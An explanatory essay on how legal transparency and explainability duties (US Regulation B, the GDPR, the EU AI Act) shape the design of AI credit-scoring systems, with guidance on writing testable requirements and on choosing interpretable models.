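# How Transparency and Explainability Requirements Shape the Design of AI Systems

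## What transparency and explainability requirements ask for

Transparency and explainability requirements oblige the people who build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to disclose information about those systems and account for their outputs. Legislatures and regulators, including bank supervisors, impose some of these requirements. Corporate customers write others into contracts, and AI laboratories adopt some for their own models. Transparency is widely accepted as a principle. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which it was the most common principle. But the principle gives engineers little guidance, because "make the system transparent" can mean at least four things, each of which needs a different component.

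### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 15,000 euros. The bank uses a scoring model bought from a software company. The model uses about forty inputs, including her income, existing debts, time in her job and any missed payments, to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. It estimates 14 percent. The bank lends only when the estimate is 10 percent or lower, so it refuses her application.

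Before the bank used the model, its credit officers needed information about the system as a whole: what the software company designed it to predict, which borrowers the company tested it on, how often it makes mistakes, and for which groups it performs worse. Documentation, backed by a programme of tests, provides this information. Because the document is the same for every applicant, it cannot show why the bank turned down this particular applicant.

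She wants reasons for this decision, so the bank needs a method that takes the model and her inputs and, soon after the refusal, returns the few factors that counted most against her, in words she can use.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct later which inputs, model version and steps produced an output. Suppose a woman complains about a decision eight months after it was made. She has since changed jobs and the software company has retrained the model twice, so running the current model on her current data would not reproduce the original result. The complaints department needs records of the original inputs, the model version, the score, the limit in force at the time and the name of any officer who signed.

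An inspector from a supervisory authority may suspect a wider problem, such as that the model gives lower scores to people from certain districts. One woman's file is not enough to check this. The inspector also needs a secure way to run the model on test cases they choose, access to the training data, and engineers who can answer questions.

A bank can do well on one of these requirements and fail the rest. Giving the inspector every line of code does not help the applicant understand the decision. If the bank prints reasons on every refusal letter but keeps no logs, it cannot show a year later that the reasons were true. The requirements also take effect at different times. Somebody must run the tests behind the documentation before release, and logging has to work from the first decision, because nobody can record a decision's inputs once they have changed.

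A separate requirement is to tell people that content is AI-made or that they are talking to a machine. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), this has applied in the European Union (EU) since 2 August 2026.

### The basic terms

Transparency means making information about an AI system's purpose, data, limits, workings and decisions available to the people who need it, though not necessarily to the public. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* does not generally require disclosure of source code or proprietary datasets, partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

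Explainability is a system's ability to give information that helps a particular person understand some aspect of it, such as one decision. It therefore depends on who that person is. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) uses the example of linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A reasonably skilled user can understand the formula unaided, but a layperson who sees the list of weights will probably learn nothing from it and needs another tool to pick out the relevant weights and present them clearly.

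An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can see from the model itself how it reaches an output. A traditional credit scorecard, for example, adds points for steady employment, subtracts points for a missed payment, and compares the total with a pass mark. A black box is a model that a person cannot understand in this way, even with access to every parameter. A bank could publish all the millions of parameters in a neural network, and the network would still be a black box.

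Designers who use a black box usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The concern is faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reports what produced the output. Suppose the bank's explanation tool lists high debt as the reason for the refusal, when the actual reason was the applicant's short time in her job. The letter would give her a plausible but wrong reason, and she might spend a year paying off debt to no effect. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that an explanation taken directly from an interpretable model is true to the decision process by design, while post-hoc methods can distort it. Different post-hoc methods can also give very different explanations for the same data.

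They also separate explanation from justification. One can justify a self-driving car's stop for a pedestrian as lawful and safe without describing how the car turned sensor readings into braking. Similarly, a bank that writes "we lend responsibly" justifies its lending without explaining how it decides on loans.

Writers do not all use these words the same way, and some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. This inconsistency is a practical nuisance when the words appear in a contract.

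### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lenders in the United States had to explain refused loans before they began using machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in credit, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant a statement of reasons or tell her that she can ask for one. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. The lender can't cite only its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score.

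The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the view in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders owe applicants specific reasons for a refusal even when they rely on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the duty covers black-box models from which even the lender cannot accurately identify the reasons, and a generic statement about proprietary lending standards does not satisfy it. On that reading, the disclosure rule also limits the choice of model, because a lender cannot lawfully refuse people using a model from which it cannot get accurate reasons.

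Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for denying credit, and a lender with an opaque model might simply tick the closest one. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) states that lenders may not rely on the checklist when it fails to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. For example, if a model marks an applicant down for the pattern of her card spending, the lender may not tick "insufficient income" just because it is the closest option.

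The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only where it is needed to reduce compliance burdens. The bureau's positions have changed enough that another firm, Morgan Lewis, keeps a running list, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which it updated in April 2026.

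The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the statute and the regulation in place. Designers still have to plan for the duty to give specific, principal reasons, which never came from a circular, so it applies whether or not the 2023 circular still stands. It is now less clear how strictly the federal agency will read that duty when a lender says its system is too complex to explain.

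Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons. Its official commentary gives two example methods for credit scoring systems and accepts others. Finding the reasons is manageable with a scorecard, because the lender can see where the applicant lost points. When forty inputs interact inside a neural network, which reasons count as "principal" depends on the method chosen to measure them.

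### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers all kinds of automated decisions, including those about credit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still express their view, contest the outcome and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

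Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of one's own case, a dispute that Gyevnar and colleagues trace. The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The articles leave it unclear whether the information is due before the decision, as a general description, or after it, as an account of the result. The difference matters a lot to a designer, because a general description is a page of text that the bank writes once, while an account of the result needs a component that runs for every applicant.

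The broader reading now has more support. According to the research group AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that the person is entitled to a sufficiently detailed explanation of the method of calculation and to the reasons for a certain result. The court has since upheld a right to an explanation in its 2025 ruling on the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet.

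A working party of European data protection authorities advised that companies need not supply complex mathematics but should find clear and comprehensive ways to inform people. This makes the information easier to understand, but it leaves room for thin explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that low-quality automated decisions may become acceptable so long as each comes with some explanation, even one that the person cannot use to challenge the result. Others reply that the right to contest should set the standard. On that view, the bank's letter is good enough if it lets the applicant see that the bank had her income wrong, or argue that her time in her job should count for less. This reading seems more useful to developers, because they can check whether an explanation meets the standard.

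### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including scoring people's creditworthiness (point 5(b)), with an exception for fraud detection. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

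Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, circumstances that could lower that accuracy, foreseeable risks, and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. The instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such capacity could read this qualifier as an exemption, although the general duty to make the output interpretable would remain.

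*Article 14* of the Commission's text covers human oversight and affects the design of the interface. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. The bank's loan officers therefore probably need to see more than "14 percent, refuse" on their screens, but the article does not list what else the screen should show.

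*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime, with traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a police database, the article lists the minimum contents of these logs: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit models. The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute notes in its engineering guide, so the software company has to work out which fields the bank will need to answer a complaint.

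All three of those articles place the design duty on the provider, mainly for the deployer's benefit. The European Commission's *Article 86* instead gives a right to the person affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on output from a system listed in Annex III (critical infrastructure excepted), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require full automation, so it still applies if a loan officer reads the score and then decides. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it does not duplicate any right to an explanation that the GDPR already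 gives her.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The same standard appears in the GDPR debate, though Article 86 itself requires only that the explanation be "clear and meaningful".

In 2026, a new Article 75a gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, the power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents needed for an assessment. The Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover to get complete answers during an inspection. It mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority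 would normally supervise a bank's scoring model.

### Which duties apply, and since when

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors.

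| Provision | Who owes it to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | Lender to refused applicant | Already in force |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Organisation that decides, to the person concerned | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Provider, mainly to deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
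| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 75a(6) | Company to the AI Office | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. *Article 86*, a page on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, still gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. On the face of the text, a bank already owes its refused applicants an explanation, but the software company need not design the model to be interpretable until December 2027, sixteen months after that date. Until then, a bank that wants to be safe has to require an interpretable model in its contract with the supplier.

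Whether people can rely on the right in the meantime is less clear. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no system yet legally counts as high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) also creates a grace period. The Act applies to companies with high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if those systems undergo significant design changes after it. Read literally, this could also exempt a bank with an existing model from Article 86. The text allows that argument, though a court might well reject it because it would leave the right with little effect.

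The grace period also gives providers a reason not to improve existing systems. According to the preamble to the European Union's amendment, a provider may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays unchanged, but any significant change brings the full set of duties. A software company that rebuilds an old scoring model in 2028 to make it more interpretable could trigger obligations that it would avoid by leaving the model alone. For systems meant for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

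### What the laws leave to the designer

No provision in the table names a type of model or prescribes a method of explanation, though the two examples in the commentary to Regulation B come closest to prescribing one. The bank may use a scorecard or a neural network and explain the result with any technique, provided that the outcome is "specific", "meaningful", "sufficiently transparent" or "clear". Whoever designs the system must work out how to meet those standards.

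This restraint is defensible. The OECD accepts that explainability can take different forms in different contexts, and warns that requiring it may make some systems less accurate, because designers may have to cut the number of variables to what people can follow. A law that prescribed scorecards would impose that loss of accuracy everywhere, including where a refused applicant gains little from a scorecard, and one that prescribed a single explanation technique would probably be out of date within a few years. EU lawmakers meant technical standards to supply the missing detail, but the standards are late. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared, several member states had also not yet appointed the authorities that a designer might consult.

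Designers who look to computer science for the detail face what Gyevnar and colleagues call the "transparency gap". Research on explainable AI, they argue, treats transparency as a property of an algorithm in isolation and as an end in itself. The AI Act treats it as a property of the whole arrangement of system, users, developers and institutions, and as a means to other ends such as accountability and the protection of rights. They were writing in 2023 about a draft of the Act, but the final text supports their argument. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to whether the provider and deployer can meet their other obligations. Only three of the twelve items it lists for the instructions for use concern explaining or interpreting the system's output. Larsson and Heintz found much the same imbalance in a report on "algorithmic transparency", in which one of the seven points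 was about algorithms and the others dealt with matters such as data, goals and compliance.

For the refused loan, a typical research tool would rank the forty inputs by their contribution to the 14 percent. Under Article 86 the applicant can also ask what part the score played in the procedure, including whether an officer looked at her file, whether the officer could have overruled the model, and why the limit was 10 percent. She would have had the loan if the limit had been 15 percent. The bank's management set the limit, so even a perfectly faithful account of the model would leave out the fact that decided her case.

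The gap also raises awkward questions about responsibility. Many explanation tools are complex enough to meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Gyevnar and colleagues ask whether a provider has failed in its diligence if the scoring model works properly but the provider chose a third-party tool that explains it incorrectly. They found no guidance in the draft on how to certify that a system is transparent, and saw a risk that providers would end up judging themselves.

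They advise asking which design decisions help the law's purposes and which get in the way, instead of reading the transparency articles as engineering instructions. This is a persuasive account of what the legislators were doing. It is less help to the software company's engineers, who cannot run a test for "sufficiently". Before they write any code, they have to agree with the bank on who will read each explanation and what that reader must be able to do with it.

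## Writing a requirement that can be built and tested

A bank that wants its scoring software to satisfy the law might write into the supplier's contract that "the credit system shall be transparent". That requirement is no more precise than the law, and the bank cannot use it to reject a bad delivery. In requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with identifying and documenting what a system must do, practitioners have long turned such vague wishes into testable statements. Since about 2019, researchers in the field have tried to do the same for explainability.

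### Why explainability counts as a quality requirement

A functional requirement names something the system does, such as printing a refusal letter. A quality requirement describes how the system must be or behave while doing its work. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) treats quality requirements as attributes of a system or constraints on it, and includes explainability among them.

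A programmer can add a refusal letter without changing the rest of the software. But if the letter must give the true reasons, the requirement affects every part of the system that can influence a decision: the inputs, the model, any lending rule that runs before or after the model, and the database that must store the data the model used. If any of these can cause a refusal without reporting it, some letters will be wrong.

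Engineers still have to build functions to achieve a quality. Chazette and colleagues describe a team that starts with an abstract goal, a smart home that makes its residents comfortable, and agrees on a concrete function, dimming the lights when a resident is tired. The team then has to check how that function affects the system's other qualities. Partly because qualities depend on functions in this way, it is not settled whether explainability should be classed as a quality or a function. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, want it to count as a function. That might get it a budget and a test plan, which vague qualities often lack. But a team might also add an explanation screen in the last month of the project and consider the job done.

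### The parts of the sentence

In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed a template: system S must be explainable for group G in context C with respect to aspect Y of X, the thing explained. They applied it to a hypothetical hiring system, with the long-term aim of certifying software as explainable. For the refused loan, S is the scoring system, G is refused applicants, C is reading a letter at home without help, X is the refusal, and Y is the set of factors that counted most against the applicant. A different Y, such as why the bank set its limit at 10 percent, requires a different explanation from a different department.

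The group has its own slot because whether a system is explainable depends on who needs the explanation. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) describes a hypothetical car navigation system that routes the driver off the motorway for one junction after a radio message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, while an ordinary driver would need a symbol on the map.

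Bohlender and Köhl judge an explanation by a representative reader, who has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group. The map symbol can still count as an explanation if one driver cannot read maps. This test is practical, but it lets a team exclude readers who are hard to serve. For example, a spoken explanation is useless to a deaf driver. That does not count as a failure if the team assumed that representative drivers can hear. A bank makes a similar choice when it decides how well its representative applicant reads the language of the letter.

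They also require that the reader understand, not just feel that she does. One way to check is to see what she can do afterwards, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug. Even that can mislead, because an engineer who is given the fix can apply it without understanding the bug.

Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, started from what organisations had already promised. They analysed the AI ethics guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish: nine professional services and software companies, five consumer businesses and two public bodies. Fourteen had guidelines on transparency, and 13 of those included explainability. From the guidelines the researchers drew four components of a requirement: the addressee (to whom to explain), the aspect (what to explain), the context (in what situation) and the explainer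 (who or what explains). They arranged these in a template modelled on the "user story", a one-sentence format common in agile software development:

As a [type of addressee], I want explanations of [an aspect] of [the system] from [an explainer] in [a context].

Köhl's form does not include the explainer, meaning who or what gives the explanation, and the guidelines covered it least. Only two of the 16 organisations mentioned an explainer. One suggested AI that explains itself, and the other proposed explainability tools without describing any.

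In one of the template's examples, a user wants the system to give understandable explanations of its behaviour while they are using it. The example fills every slot, but no product could clearly fail the requirement because it doesn't set a measure of "understandable". *Transparency and explainability of AI systems* (2023) reports what the group learned when it later tried the template with practitioners at the company Solita. Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, built a more detailed template for software that recognises the phase of an operation from sensors in the operating theatre. Feedback on their first version was that the process needed to be simpler, so they cut it down.

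### Rewriting "the credit system shall be transparent"

A testable requirement needs a time limit and a pass mark as well as the slots above. The bank's sentence then becomes three requirements, one for each kind of reader. The numbers are illustrative, and a real bank would negotiate them with its supplier.

| Reader and occasion | Content | Time limit | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant, reading the letter at home | Up to four factors that did most to raise her estimated risk, each with the entry in her file it comes from | One working day after the decision | At least 40 of 50 lay readers, given a sample letter and the file behind it, find the wrong entry that led to the refusal |
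| Loan officer, reviewing an estimate between 8 and 15 percent | The inputs that moved the estimate most, and any that are missing or outside the range the supplier tested | Two seconds after opening the file | In a trial with 20 files, ten of them with a planted data error, officers catch at least eight errors on average |
| Complaints handler, up to five years after the decision | The original inputs, model version, estimate, limit in force and name of any officer who signed | Ten minutes after the request | For 50 past decisions picked at random, the stored model gives the recorded estimate every time |

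The applicant's letter limits which inputs the model can use. Suppose the model uses a "spending stability index" that combines two years of card payments into one number. An applicant cannot check that number against her bank statements, so letters that cite it will probably fail the test with lay readers. Before training the model, the software company has to replace the index with inputs that have a plain meaning or find a way to break it down.

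Showing the explanation on the officer's screen limits when the system can compute it. Some explanation methods run the model many times on altered inputs. If that takes thirty seconds, the company must either choose a faster method or compute the explanation when the application arrives. The pass mark also affects the layout. Officers can't spot a wrong income figure on a chart that shows only how much income counted toward the decision, so the screen has to show the figure itself.

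To meet the complaints handler's needs, the company must stop overwriting the old model when it retrains. It must keep each version, along with the code that prepared its inputs, runnable for five years. The bank also needs a contractual right to use retired versions, which rules out a hosted service that the supplier updates without notice.

There is still a gap in the applicant's requirement. The 50 readers see a few sample letters, so the bank could pass the test and go on to send false reasons to thousands of other people. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, address this problem. They compared earlier definitions, including Köhl's, and drew up a list of requirements for systems that explain themselves. Under the general demand for explainability they put nine more specific ones:

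- The system has some means of producing explanations.
- The explanations contribute to the reader's understanding.
- The reader can take in their presentation.
- The reader can interpret their content.
- They are correct.
- They are "good", meaning both correct and measurably helpful.
- The system can adapt their timing.
- It can adapt their scope, from one case to general behaviour.
- Engineers can model the reader, the context, the system and the explanation itself.

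Leue and colleagues revise the definition of an explanation, mainly by adding correctness. Information counts only if it is provably correct and measurably helps a representative reader understand. They also distinguish the situation in which something happens from the one in which someone explains it. In their example, Bob gives up on a smart coffee machine that won't take his order, and later gets a message on his phone saying the machine was cleaning itself. The refused applicant also gets her explanation after the event.

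The support for the list is thin. The researchers checked it against two traffic scenarios they made up, and they did not build a system. "Provably correct" is also too much to ask of the bank. The researchers have in mind systems that engineers design from formal models, from which one can deduce an explanation, and a neural network trained on past loans has no such model. A measured rate is more realistic. For example, in 95 of 100 sampled refusals, replacing the named factors with a typical approved borrower's values should lower the estimated risk more than replacing the same number of unnamed factors. Accuracy should be a separate requirement from readability, because a letter can meet either one without the other, and the remedies differ.

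### How explanations affect other qualities

Each new requirement competes with others that the bank already has. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, compiled a catalogue of these interactions. They reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and extracted 57 qualities that explainability might affect, marking each with a plus, a minus or both. Seven participants in a workshop, mostly academics in requirements engineering, then worked through the list without seeing the signs and compared their judgements with the literature. Some entries that matter to a lender are:

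| Quality | How explanations can help | How they can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Users find what they want more easily | Too much information overwhelms users and clutters the interface |
| User's speed | Extra information can shorten the time needed for a judgement | Reading and analysing explanations takes time |
| System's speed | None listed for efficiency | Explanations need loading time, memory and computation |
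| Security | Users learn how the protection really works and adapt to it | Disclosed details help people attack or game the system |
| Privacy | Developers discover inputs that correlate with sensitive information and can remove them | An explanation may itself reveal sensitive information |
| Maintainability | Developers get information about the model and the system's logic | The explanation component is one more thing to maintain |
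| Development cost | None listed | Extra components take extra effort and time |

The catalogue works as a checklist for a design meeting. It doesn't give the size of the effects, so a designer learns that explanations may slow the system down but not whether the delay is a millisecond or a minute. For many of the qualities it lists, explanations can be either helpful or harmful, depending on the design.

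Explainability can conflict with adaptability. Chazette and colleagues mention financial software whose explanation module is affected when lending regulations change. Suppose a new rule forbids loans to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. The software company adds a check that runs before the scoring model, but the explanation component uses only data from the model. An applicant with payments at 43 percent of income is refused, and the letter gives her short time in her job as the reason. That was the largest factor in her score, but the score played no part in the decision. To fix this, the company has to connect the new check to the explanation component, write a new reason in plain words and repeat the test with lay readers, and it has to do the same for every later rule.

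The company could avoid much of this by sending all refusals through a single component that rejects any rule without a reason text. That takes more work at the start and makes urgent rule changes slower. Going without such a component may create even more work, since Chazette and colleagues warn that in some architectures it may be impossible to add a module and keep the system explainable.

Gaming causes a different conflict. Suppose the letters give exact weights, and a loan broker collects a few hundred letters. The broker works out that closing an unused credit card a month before applying lowers the estimated risk by two points, and tells every client to do it. This doesn't make the clients more likely to repay, so the input gradually stops predicting risk and the bank approves more bad loans. The bank can respond by naming the factors without their weights, but it then has to repeat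 the earlier test, because 40 of 50 readers may no longer be able to find the wrong entry in a vaguer letter. It could also drop inputs that applicants can easily change without changing their risk. That would let it disclose more about the rest, because an applicant who pays off debt to improve her score also becomes a safer borrower. I would expect a designer to try this option first, though it may reduce accuracy somewhat.

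### What went wrong with ordinary methods

In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) tested whether established methods are enough when teams apply them to explainability. They worked with eight practitioners at Daimler Truck. The case was Active Side Guard Assist, a safety feature that the company's trucks need under EU and UN rules. The participants thought aloud while they used nine common methods, three for each stage. Three groups first gathered requirements, each with a different method. The researchers and participants then merged the results into one document, reshuffled the groups to write specifications from it, and finally tried to validate what they had.

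Participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their jobs, so interviews produced abstract and conflicting requirements. A few people dominated the brainstorming sessions, which drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety. Participants who used task analysis, which breaks a job into steps, could not tell at which step an explanation belonged.

Writing the requirements down did not fix this. In structured natural language, explainability overlapped with fairness and accountability, and participants were unsure how to make it measurable. Use case diagrams, which show who does what with a system, could not easily represent a concern that affects the whole system. Softgoal graphs, which map how goals help or hinder one another, showed the trade-offs, but participants found them complex and hard to manage without a stable picture of the system.

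By the validation stage, the participants had few definite requirements to validate. When they discussed user feedback and walkthroughs, they often focused on whether the wording was clear, although they were meant to check whether an explanation would help a driver. The regulations came up only during the compliance check, and the participants struggled to interpret them without a lawyer present. Habiba and colleagues conclude that vagueness from the first stage carried through to the last.

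These are preliminary results from one company, and only one of the eight participants had advanced experience in requirements work. The study also made no comparison with another quality such as usability, so some of the difficulties may be common to all quality requirements. Still, the sequence is believable. A form with a field for the reader would have exposed the disagreement about explanations in the first session, although the study did not test whether the form would have settled it.

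In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) collected 24 properties of good requirements from the literature and from interviews with three developers, then asked 20 practitioners to rate and rank a shortened list of 21. The resulting guideline for writing requirements covers ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity (one demand per requirement), objectivity, clear terminology and completeness. Each has a writing rule, such as replacing "fast" with a measurable term. Practitioners also ranked correctness highly, but the guideline omits it because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what the user needs.

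They then built the guideline into a tool that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to draft a requirement, check it against the ten properties and suggest revisions. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and three with the tool, working from complaints in app reviews. The average time fell 23.5 percent, from 1 minute 51 seconds by hand to 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool. The difference was only just significant in the main analysis (p = 0.049). Everyone did the manual task first, so some of the gain may come from practice.

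In a separate online study, 18 developers compared the manual and tool-supported versions. On a scale from −3 to +3, the median rating for how well the text would help them implement the requirement was 1.5 for the manual versions and 2 for the tool-supported ones, but the difference was not significant. The median rating for writing quality was 1 for both. When asked which version would be more useful for implementation, developers chose the manual one 107 times and the tool-supported one 124 times, with 93 ties.

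Participants had the guideline in both conditions, so the experiment measures the effect of the tool but not whether the guideline itself improves requirements. A saving of 26 seconds is also small compared with the work wasted by building the wrong thing. Of the two worst-rated outputs, one called for in-app explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It suggested tooltips and clear error messages but did not specify which parts were confusing or when the help should appear. The other called for error-free juice quantities in a shopping list. The tool had reworded a bug report that had nothing to do with explanation.

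Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three ways to respond to a user's question: answer the user directly, put an explanation in the product, or change the product so that the question no longer arises. If applicants keep asking why the bank's form rejected their income, a better input field may help more than an explanation. Asking users what they want explained is unreliable, because they tend to say yes to any explanation whose drawbacks aren't obvious to them.

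### The cost of adding the requirement late

Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026), in *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems*, argue that introducing explainability late can affect the choice of model, the trade-off with performance and the architecture, and that late changes to requirements tend to raise costs and rework. This is a general lesson from software engineering, and they do not measure it for explainability. *An initial Theory to Understand and Manage Requirements Engineering Debt in Practice* (2022) reports a survey of practitioners on poor or missing requirements of all kinds. The main consequence respondents described was rework, including redesign and code changes. One had worked on projects that had to redo several features because the people responsible did not know the requirements.

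Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, applied their method to two scenarios and found that once the requirements were ready, development could take as little as two hours per sentence of explanation. At that rate, one sentence for each of the scoring model's forty inputs would take 80 hours, about two working weeks. But this is the low end, and it excludes finding out what to explain, which is where the Daimler Truck participants got stuck.

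Some of the bank's three requirements would be much harder to add late than others. The officer's screen is probably the easiest to add to a finished product, provided the system can compute explanations quickly enough. To produce the applicant's letter, the company might have to replace inputs and retrain the model, and a significant design change can also end an older system's exemption under the EU's AI Act. The bank cannot restore records for the complaints handler if it never kept them.

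Teams can look for explanation needs before they build the first prototype. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) examines whether analysts can find these needs in use case tables, which are written descriptions of how people will use a system. For the credit system, such a table might have a row for "applicant disputes a refusal". An analyst who reads that row and asks what the complaints handler will need can identify the storage requirement while it is still easy to meet.

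## Choosing between an interpretable model and a black box

To produce truthful refusal letters, the software company can either build an interpretable model and read the reasons off it, or build a black box and attach a separate explanation method. The explanation method may give false reasons, so the second option makes sense only if the black box predicts repayment noticeably better.

The bank's data form a table, with a row for each past borrower and a column for each of the forty inputs. Every column in such a table means something, such as income in euros. Images and text pose a different problem because a single pixel or word fragment means little by itself.

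### Trees and rules short enough to read

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a loan applicant has missed a payment in the past year and, if she hasn't, the next might be whether her debt payments exceed 40 percent of her income. Each route through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree with six leaves is easy to follow, but one with 200 is hardly better than a black box, even though each question is simple.

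Ordinary programs grow a tree greedily. They pick the question that best separates good borrowers from bad ones, then the best follow-up, and never go back to revise an earlier choice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. The alternative is to search for the whole tree that minimises a single sum:

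share of training cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

The designer sets λ, the penalty for each leaf in the decision tree. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to justify its penalty. Finding the best tree is hard because the number of possible trees grows rapidly as inputs are added.

A program called CORELS builds interpretable models in the form of lists of if-then rules. Using records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions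 and that needs more than 130 factors.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary decision trees with those built by GOSDT, a program that searches for the best sparse trees. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but took roughly 100 times as long to train. The study capped the final training of each model at five minutes, so a bank that retrains twice a year would barely notice the difference, but a firm that retrains a fraud model every hour might.

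### A curve for each input

A tree with six leaves can give at most six different estimates, which is crude for a bank that lends at 10 percent and refuses at 11. A generalised additive model (GAM) can use all forty inputs and grade applicants finely. It stays readable because it limits how the inputs combine:

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and β₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a curve that turns one input, such as income, into an amount added to or subtracted from the sum. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two inputs together, and the model includes only selected pairs. The function g converts the chance into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the sum can be any number while a chance must be between 0 and 1.

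With invented figures, the refused applicant's 14 percent might break down like this:

| Part of the sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.60 |
| Short time in her job | +0.60 |
| Existing debt | +0.30 |
| Income | −0.25 |
| Income and loan size together | +0.08 |
| Everything else | +0.05 |
| Total | −1.82, or 14 percent |

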